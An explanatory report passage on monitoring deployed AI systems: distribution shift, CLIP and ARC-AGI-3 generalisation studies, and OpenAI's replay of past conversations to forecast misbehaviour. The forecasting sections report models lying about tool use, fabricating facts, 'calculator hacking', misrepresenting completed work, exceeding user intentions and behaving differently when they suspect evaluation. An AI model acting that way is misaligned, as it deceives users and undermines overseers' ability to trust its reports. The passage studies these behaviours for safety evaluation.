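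As with other significance tests, the result depends on batch size. For the same two hospitals, the score averaged 0.04 with 25 patients and 0.54 with 1,000. A small clinic using the published threshold could therefore miss a shift that a large hospital would detect. The score for the move to the second hospital never reached the alarm threshold of 0.90. The researchers describe all these thresholds as illustrative, and they tested the procedure only on past data. The score also cannot detect a change in the correct answers.

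Standards are even scarcer for generative systems such as chatbots. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), documents problems but does not set requirements. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with the system, security, legal compliance and effects on society.

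In the first area, those problems include detecting drift, setting a baseline and deciding how large a decline should prompt action. Participants also reported a lack of high-quality reference answers for checking a system's outputs. In the Indian programme, three ophthalmologists could supply such an answer for most photographs. A chatbot's operator would first have to decide what counts as a good reply to each sampled request, and reading those requests may expose users' private information.

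## Experiments on whether broadly trained models need familiar inputs

Developers who train a retinal grading model on one kind of photograph can say fairly precisely which inputs would be new to it, but developers of a language model trained on much of the internet usually can't. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think such a model rarely receives unfamiliar inputs and handles them well enough when it does. Others think it does well where its training data are dense and fails elsewhere, and that it looks adaptable only because the data cover so much. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, took a position close to the second view in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), arguing that language models still depend on task-specific training, although that training now uses chains of reasoning about the tasks instead of the task data itself.

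Whether broadly trained models need familiar inputs affects how much an operator can infer from a clean record. The worst-case limit on the failure rate assumes that a system fails on every input of a new kind. If broadly trained models handle most new inputs correctly, that assumption is far too pessimistic. Checking whether inputs lie outside the convex hull of the training data can't settle the question, because almost all new inputs do, whether or not the model handles them well.

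### Ways to measure resemblance

When the training data are public, researchers can search them for the closest match to each test input. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this for CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* Their version was trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They tested it on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the kinds of object in ImageNet. About 3.1% of these drawings had near-copies in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had near-copies in ImageNet's training photographs.

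The researchers scored the similarity of two images by comparing their representations, with a score of 1 for duplicates. CLIP recognised up to 69% of the drawings that had duplicates in its training data, but only 35% of those whose closest training image scored 0.38.

This comparison doesn't show that the duplicates caused the better results. The web probably has more drawings of dogs than of carburettors, but dogs may also be easier to recognise. To separate the two explanations, researchers can remove the similar images and retrain the model, but each version of CLIP took several days to train on eight specialised processors. Training small models on artificial data takes less computing time and lets researchers know every example a model has seen, but the results may not apply to larger models.

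### Removing near-copies, then whole styles

In the same 2023 study, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues retrained CLIP after removing the LAION images most similar to the test drawings. For each drawing, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left a training set no more similar to the drawings than ImageNet's.

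Deleting the closest training images lowered CLIP's accuracy on the drawings from 50.2% to 44.8%. Based on earlier results, the researchers would expect a network trained only on ImageNet, and equally accurate on photographs, to score about 14% on the drawings. The closest images therefore accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, a similar deletion lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

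However, if a test image was a drawing of a dog, the method deleted similar drawings from the training set but kept drawings of other things, such as cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) removed the whole style instead. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained a classifier to distinguish natural images, mostly photographs, from renditions such as sketches and paintings. They set its threshold so that about 98% of the images it accepted as natural were correctly classified. This gave them 57 million natural images, and a second classifier found 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP on several sets of 57 million images and tested it on collections from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

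| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on natural images. A general difference in training set quality would probably have affected both. The full effect of removing renditions may be larger, because at 98% precision about a million of the supposedly natural images could have been something else. But 17.8% accuracy on renditions is far above chance, so CLIP applied some of what it had learned from photographs to them.

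When trained without renditions, CLIP's accuracy on most rendition tests was about 0.4 times that of a model trained on an equally large random sample. This ratio changed little across training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The researchers therefore expect the same for larger sets, which is reasonable, although their largest set was only about a seventh the size of LAION-400M.

The results of 2023 and 2024 are compatible. The 2023 training data still contained at least 11 million renditions after the researchers deleted near-copies for six test sets at once. CLIP had seen many drawings and many dogs, and may have combined the two to recognise a drawing of a dog. The 2023 paper raised this explanation but did not test it. CLIP usually failed after training on almost no drawings. If the explanation is correct, a model can do without near-copies of an input but needs examples of the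 input's main features. Whether a drawing counts as familiar then depends on how finely someone divides inputs into types, a choice that also affects the Good–Turing estimate.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that CLIP needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them when it had trained on more natural images. Broad training made a new style easier to learn, but CLIP still needed examples of that style. An operator who finds no near-copies of a new input in the training data therefore has only weak evidence that the model will fail on it.

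### Reasoning steps in small language models

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can combine familiar reasoning steps. They trained small models from scratch on strings of letters, using two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models learned to write out the intermediate steps before giving an answer, which is called *chain-of-thought* reasoning.

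The models were right every time on the kinds of two-step problem they had trained on. The researchers then trained models on three combinations (replacing twice, replacing then moving, and moving then replacing) and tested them on moving twice. For APPLE, the correct steps are PPLEA and then PLEAP. The models wrote the reasoning correctly in every case but almost always gave the wrong final answer, so only 0.01% of the solutions were entirely correct.

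The opposite happened when models had practised the two operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. They gave the right answer with the wrong reasoning every time, because they kept to the order they knew and the order doesn't affect the result. An evaluator who checked only the answers would not have noticed that the models hadn't followed the required procedure.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to produce four. But they learned new combinations quickly, generally needing about 15 examples of the new kind per 100,000 training examples. Similarly, CLIP needed relatively few renditions after training on many photographs.

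Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on how badly a model can do on new problems. If B is the largest possible loss on a single problem, then apart from a term for sampling error:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B · (total variation distance between training and test problems)

When all the test problems are new, the distance is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, which is more than the largest possible loss. The bound is therefore consistent with both success and failure on new problems, and the evidence for failure comes from the experiments.

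One objection to those experiments is that the models were trained only on letter puzzles. Training on just three combinations does little to make a model learn the operations as separate parts that it can rearrange. A large language model's training data includes many examples of people combining steps in different ways, and CLIP's training data also included many objects in many styles.

Zhao and colleagues varied the size of their models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and found similar results throughout. Size alone didn't help, but the larger models were still trained on the same narrow data. As a better test of broad training, they also finetuned two broadly trained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the puzzles. These models also got worse as the test problems moved away from the finetuning data. But finetuning on a few patterns may have trained the models to repeat those patterns,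 which is different from giving a broadly trained model a new instruction. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that letter puzzles lack the variety of natural language, and that nobody outside the companies that build large commercial models knows exactly what those models were trained on.

### Unfamiliar games as a test of current systems

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether the strongest current models can learn something new, and it doesn't require the tester to know what they were trained on. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The designers avoided words, numbers and resemblance to existing video games. They also considered two of their games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

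Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder, and the designers deliberately made them unlike the public ones. Ten untrained people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two people finished it.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and a model needs 20, the model earns (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that matches a person's efficiency on the first level but finishes no others earns 6.7%.

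In the April revision of its results, *ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the leading models when the test was released in March 2026. A model could get that score by finishing the first level of about one game in 13 and nothing else. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. It also describes how Astra wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves.

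These scores come from hidden games, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain them. The foundation accepts a small risk of leaks, however, because it runs the models through the companies' servers. The scores are strong evidence against the claim that language models fail whenever they meet an unfamiliar task. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called Astra a step change in solving novel environments.

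### How much the test set-up matters

The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's Standard *harness* (a harness is the software that connects a model to the games). This harness lets any model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the Standard result as the one the benchmark supports. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Both tests included unfamiliar games, so Astra probably missed most of the points with the Standard harness because it lost track of its earlier reasoning.

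The same problem may have lowered the scores of older models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the score with those settings at 38.3%, compared with 7.8% in the official test. That is nearly a fivefold increase, so the two comparisons probably use different starting points. Some of the early failures reflected poor memory, so the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is an imprecise measure of how much better models have become at handling novelty.

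A harness designed for particular games can fail to help on others. Researchers built harnesses using three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, up from zero without it. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness.

### Possible training on similar games

A hidden test prevents a model from memorising the exact games, but developers can still train the model on similar ones. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Their puzzles are coloured grids, with each colour written as a number. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which are the codes the tests use, although the prompt had not mentioned the codes or named the test. This is good evidence that the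 model had seen such puzzles before, but it doesn't show how much that helped.

Narrow training can produce high scores on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the ARC tests. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC puzzles, that solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. Training and answering together took roughly four hours on one processor. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the approach solved about 17%.

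The evidence on ARC-AGI-3 is indirect. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public and has not explained why the model's score jumped. The Decoder compares the result with Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a Witness game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, but the test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. A single game is also weak evidence, since a model's score on one game can vary for many reasons.

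The same question applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released more than five months after the format became public. If OpenAI trained it on many similar games, the hidden games would have been new to Astra in the way that a new drawing of a dog was new to CLIP. Astra would still have had to work out each game's rules, but exploring a grid and guessing at a goal would have been familiar. An experiment like the removal of renditions would answer the question, but it would require training a model of Astra's size without any such games.

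Even if Astra had not been trained on similar games, its success on ARC-AGI-3 would not carry over to every new request. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. As R&D World reports, it points out that the games are bounded and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A model can therefore try a move, see what happens and correct its idea of the rules. A chatbot user who asks for an unusual contract usually wants a sound draft at once, and the model may get no sign that a clause is wrong. Developers would need to test the model on new requests of that kind to estimate how often it fails on them.

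## Replaying past conversations to forecast an assistant's behaviour

A developer that already runs an assistant can get a large supply of realistic requests by keeping people's conversations with the previous model. Replaying them with a new model shows how that model would have answered. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they call *deployment simulation*, on the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT.

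Most safety tests use prompts written or chosen to be difficult. OpenAI's hard-prompt tests, for example, use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Such tests may show that a model can fail, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. GPT-5 produced disallowed sexual content for 5.4% of the hard prompts, but in only about 0.07% of its ordinary replies.

### How deployment simulation works

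1. The developer samples user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the developer adds any important ones to its list of categories.
4. The developer fixes a grading procedure for each category and counts how many replies fall into it. If 40 of 200,000 replies claim work that the model has not done, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
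5. After release, the developer grades real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares the rates with the forecasts.

Past conversations already contain each kind of request in its natural proportion, so replaying them, unlike importance weighting, doesn't require an estimate of how common each kind will be. But replay assumes that people will send the new model a similar mix of requests.

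The method also simulates only one reply per conversation. The earlier replies still come from the old model, although the new one might have taken the conversation in a different direction. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

GPT-5 Thinking, a language model, graded both the simulated replies and the real ones, so any misbehaviour it overlooks is missing from both the forecast and the measured outcome. A close match between the two is therefore evidence that the replay was realistic, but not that the grades were right.

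### The conversations in the study

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and left out a good deal of traffic:

- users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
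- Temporary Chats
- OpenAI's own employees
- customers of ChatGPT Enterprise
- software that reaches the models through OpenAI's programming interface
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- any conversation with an attached file

They excluded the same traffic when they measured the real rates, so these gaps did not make the forecasts look worse. But the results don't show how well replay would predict the model's behaviour when, for example, a lawyer uploads a contract.

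### How accurate the forecasts were

For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment. Most of the other nine involve misleading the user, for example by inventing a tool's results.

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers made it by comparing simulated rates for the old and new models, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. OpenAI's hard-prompt tests cover nine of the categories. Across three releases, the real rates in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those cases, and the hard-prompt tests in seven.

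The two methods gave different results in five of these cases, and simulation was right in all five. Three of the five concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the hard extremism prompts, so the hard-prompt test predicted no change each time. Without the extremism cases, simulation would be right in nine out of ten and the hard-prompt test in seven. When smaller changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard-prompt test in 16.

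A developer could also assume that every rate will stay the same. Overall, simulation was no more accurate than this assumption. The table gives six of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
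| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple.

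Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable the number of cases they later observed would be if the forecast were correct. Simulation scored better than the no-change guess in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Common behaviours have more influence on this average, and simulation lost slightly more on fabricated facts than it gained on lying about tools.

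Simulation was more accurate than the no-change guess in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This split is of limited use because a guess of no change is bound to do well where little changed, and a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three releases. Much of this correlation probably comes from lasting differences between categories, since fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change guess.

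OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Forecasts with a typical error of this size can distinguish a common problem from a rare one, but the 21-fold error on calculator hacking makes it harder to rely on any single forecast.

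### A developer testing its own method

All the researchers worked at OpenAI, and outsiders cannot inspect the conversations. As a precaution, the team registered its forecasts and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

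After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing with the simulation. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change guess look worse than it was. They had also made an error in converting hard-prompt results into predicted rates. Correcting the second mistake reduced the simulation's lead over the hard-prompt tests from eight of nine categories to six, and they no longer describe that result as confirmatory. Both corrections weakened the case for their own method, which makes the report more credible. It would be a stronger test if another developer tried the method on its own traffic.

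The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had less testing. It found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the researchers assume that the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times. Their evidence is one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. When they later ran the audit on a simulation of that release, it detected the hacking.

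### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different requests, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real system. After the release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes using three rates:

- F is the forecast, from GPT-5.4 replaying conversations that people had with GPT-5.2.
- S is the rate when GPT-5.4 replays conversations that people had with GPT-5.4 itself.
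- R is GPT-5.4's real rate.

The error in the forecast is then the product of two parts:

F/R = (F/S) · (S/R)

F and S use the same model and the same simulation, so F/S measures the effect of the change in conversations. S and R use the same model and the same kind of traffic, so S/R measures how far the simulation departs from the real system. For example, if F, S and R were 10, 20 and 60, the change in conversations would make the forecast too low by a factor of two and the simulation would make it too low by a factor of three, so the forecast would be too low by a factor of six. The two errors can also cancel. If the rates were 10, 20 and 10, the forecast would be exactly right, although each error was a factor of two.

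In the real data, most of the largest errors came from the simulation, including the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replies with different software than ChatGPT uses, and they have since corrected this. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search today may return different results from the same search last month.

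This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its simulation but has little control over what people ask. However, the 2.5 figure comes from one pair of models released about three months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

The forecast also depends on which past conversations are replayed. For a typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made during the period, such as to the standing instructions included in every conversation. The study used conversations from a long period for each model, but the researchers now think the most recent ones may be a better reference set.

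### Whether a model can recognize the simulation

If models behave differently when they recognize a test, replay has another advantage over invented tests, because replayed conversations are harder to tell from real use. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and 99% to 100% of examples from conventional tests. Many conventional tests were easy to spot because they contained exam-style questions or asked for a file called "solution.py". The similar percentages for real and simulated conversations show only that this classifier found little difference between them.

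The comparison is harder for *agents*, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and the developer often can't restore everything to its earlier state. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees.

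They then showed a judge model a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the model imitating the tools had four extra resources: the original record of the task, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The researchers had tuned the instructions for both models over eight rounds, so a different judge might find differences that this one missed.

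OpenAI has since used replay in release decisions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes pre-release simulations in which GPT-5.6 exceeded users' intentions more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

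Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original tasks, which several other models had performed. Part of this gap may therefore reflect a difference between the models rather than an effect of the simulation. But if Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, 34 is too low an estimate for real use. After excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness, OpenAI still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about use inside the company, where requests differ from those of outside customers.

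### Forecasts from old public conversations

Researchers outside the company cannot replay private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute, WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll regenerated the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations with each of five newer OpenAI models, then compared the results with OpenAI's estimates of the real rates.

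The WildChat conversations were two to three years older than the traffic they were used to predict, yet the predicted misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. In their own analysis of these three models, Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent conversations. Predictions from WildChat were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour, compared with 50% for guessing.

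Old conversations may work this well because some failures depend more on the model than on the exact request. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although the models in the original conversations could not have shown that behaviour.

The predictions were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, with errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Typical forecasts were off by much less than a factor of 37. The same post reports that 95% of all predictions were within a factor of about 11, and that the average error was a factor of 3.6 across eight misalignment categories, including these six. A few extreme misses probably account for most of the 37-fold difference. But predictions for the six categories were also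 significantly worse on a score that allows for chance in small counts, so the averaging is unlikely to explain all of the weakness.

WildChat contains little of the activity those categories involve. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Companies seldom reveal a model's full reasoning, which also makes forecasting harder for outsiders. When the grader could not see the reasoning, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to recognize without knowing how unsure the model was.

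Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models with results on both tests, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether the rankings agree because WildChat picks up signs of serious misbehaviour or because both tests mainly measure general quality. The judge was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured OpenAI's models. They had no real traffic from the other companies, so they could not check how well WildChat predicts rates for those companies' models.

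### Forecasting behaviours too rare to observe

Replay counts failures, so it cannot measure a behaviour too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure with a rate of one in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, but would happen about once a day on a service with ten million conversations a day.

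In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures before anyone has seen one. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer many times and then a dangerous one. The researchers estimate the probability that a query will cause a failure, rather than recording whether it did in a single attempt. They call this the query's *elicitation probability*. It is tiny for most queries, and much of the risk often comes from the few queries where it is highest.

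The researchers found that the highest probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of queries n increases. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n, with constants a and b:

−log(−log Q(n)) ≈ a · log n + b

They fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extend it to a larger number of queries. If each probability is written as 10 to the power −k, the line means that the top query's k shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose k is 6 for the top query in 100 and 4 for the top query in 1,000, a drop of one third. It should then be about 2.7 for the top query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the top query in 100,000. The top query in 100,000 would therefore succeed about once in 60 attempts, even though few of the first 1,000 had more than one chance in 10,000.

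Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. This is imprecise but more informative than a count of zero failures. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. Across their settings, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

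The method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. In the misuse experiments this held by design because the researchers had a language model generate 100,000 queries from one set of instructions, then split them into a small test set and a large "deployment" set. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Like the Good–Turing estimate, the forecast may not hold for new kinds of requests.

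Williams and colleagues suggest a different way to measure rare failures. A developer could replay more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. This should find more failures for the same amount of computing, but it can only reweight kinds of conversation that already exist in the logs.

### How open-ended tasks differ from standardized imaging

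These studies allow a closer comparison between general assistants and the imaging systems in earlier sections. The table compares findings on six points.

| | Standardized imaging | Open-ended assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Range of inputs | Narrow. Breast screening fixes the body part, the type of machine and the views. | Very wide. Forecasts from old public chats had an average error of 2.44 times, compared with 1.75 for recent ones. |
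| Can someone list what varies? | Mostly. In Scotland, image headers linked a jump in recalls to a software upgrade. | Partly. Misbehaviour rates varied from week to week under one model, and the study did not separate the causes. |
| Can the system refuse unusual inputs? | Yes, at a cost. The quality check in the Indian retinal programme refused 20.9% of photographs. | Only sometimes. OpenAI tests whether Astra refuses legitimate requests, and treats this as a fault. |
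| Do users change what they send when the model changes? | Not directly. The Scottish images changed because of the machines' software, while the AI stayed the same. | Probably. Changes in conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 altered forecasts by up to about 2.5 times. |
| Is there a defined correct answer? | Usually. Ophthalmologists could grade 3,941 of 4,537 retinal photographs. | For some faults. Williams and colleagues graded replies against 20 written categories. |
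| Does an action alter later inputs? | Only through the patient's care. In Punjab, nine of the 28 referred patients whom researchers reached had gone for an examination. | Yes, especially for agents. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on earlier changes. |

AI systems differ by degree in how varied their inputs are. Even a system that answers one fixed medical question can receive unfamiliar images, as happened in the Indian home visits. A shop's chatbot that answers only refund questions may receive less varied inputs than the medical system.

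A list of the sources of variation can also be more or less complete. The Scottish researchers identified the software version as the cause only after the recall rate had jumped. An assistant's developer can record the language, the length of a conversation and the tools in use, much as a hospital records scanner settings. But a small change in wording can also affect the answer, and this metadata doesn't show which changes matter.

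Whether a system can refuse an input depends on its purpose and on who can handle the input instead. The retinal clinics send a patient with an unusable photograph to a specialist. The shop's chatbot has no one to pass a medical question to, but it can decline the question and still do its job. A general assistant that declined every unfamiliar request would lose much of its value.

The evidence that users adapt is indirect, because the 2.5-fold figure includes the effects of seasonal changes, news and new product features as well as people's reactions to the model. OpenAI still calls a shift caused by the release itself a major concern. For example, people who discover that a new model writes better code will probably ask it for more code. A screening tool might also change which patients doctors refer to it, but it cannot change how a patient's retina looks in the photograph it is about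 to grade.

Requests to an assistant have a correct answer less often than retinal photographs do, though some photographs are too poor for anyone to grade. Arithmetic has a right answer, and a developer can run code to see whether it works. For a letter of condolence, graders can check for specific faults but may disagree about which of two faultless letters is better.

The effect of a system's actions on its later inputs is the closest to a fundamental difference, but it separates agents from the other systems more than it separates chat from imaging. An ordinary chat reply mainly affects what the user writes next, whereas an agent that deletes a file changes what is available at every later step. An old agent's logs contain only situations that its own actions led to, so a new agent that makes different choices can soon reach situations that no log contains. Williams and colleagues note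 that the original record helps less in such cases, so the model that imitates the tools has to guess what would have happened.

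## When a good past record justifies trust

A system's record can stop predicting its performance even if nobody changes the system. This happened with a model that predicts deaths among cancer patients and, in a different way, with a fleet of driverless taxis.

### A cancer model with missing laboratory tests

Since January 2019, the University of Pennsylvania Health System has used a model to estimate the chance that a cancer outpatient will die within 180 days. When the estimate reaches 10%, the system prompts the doctor to consider discussing what care the patient would want near the end of life. In an earlier validation, the model had an AUROC of 0.89.

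Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, compared the model's results before the pandemic with those from June to December 2020. Its sensitivity fell from 58.8% to 42.3%, although the overall death rate was similar. The share of appointments it flagged as high-risk fell from 35.0% to 28.2%. KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* says the model got seven percentage points worse at predicting who would die, but that figure seems to be the fall in the share of appointments flagged, whereas sensitivity fell by 16.5 points.

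A decline in laboratory testing was probably part of the cause, because the model uses test results from the previous six months. Appointments with no recent tests rose from 17.7% to 24.1% of all appointments. The model's average predicted risk was 1.5% for these and 14.0% for the others. If the share without tests had stayed at 17.7%, the overall average in late 2020 would have been about 11.8% instead of 11.0%. The average before the pandemic was 13.2%, so the increase in appointments without recent tests accounts for roughly a third of the fall.

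The meaning of a missing test probably changed as well. Before the pandemic, it often meant that a patient was well enough not to need one. In 2020 it could also mean that a sick patient had stayed home. That would be concept shift, since the same blank entry now came with a higher risk of death.

*Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the journal version of the study, reports that the model's calibration and overall discrimination did not decline markedly. These results are compatible with a large fall in sensitivity if many risk estimates fell slightly, because a threshold can fail while the ranking stays good, as happened in breast screening. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes a similar pattern in models that predict death after surgery. For some of them, AUROC hardly changed,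 but the trade-off between predicting deaths and avoiding false alarms became much worse.

The health system could have seen within weeks that the model was flagging fewer patients, but counting the deaths it missed takes at least six months. Parikh told KFF Health News that the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt a discussion and that many institutions do not routinely monitor such tools.

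### Many cars with the same problem at once

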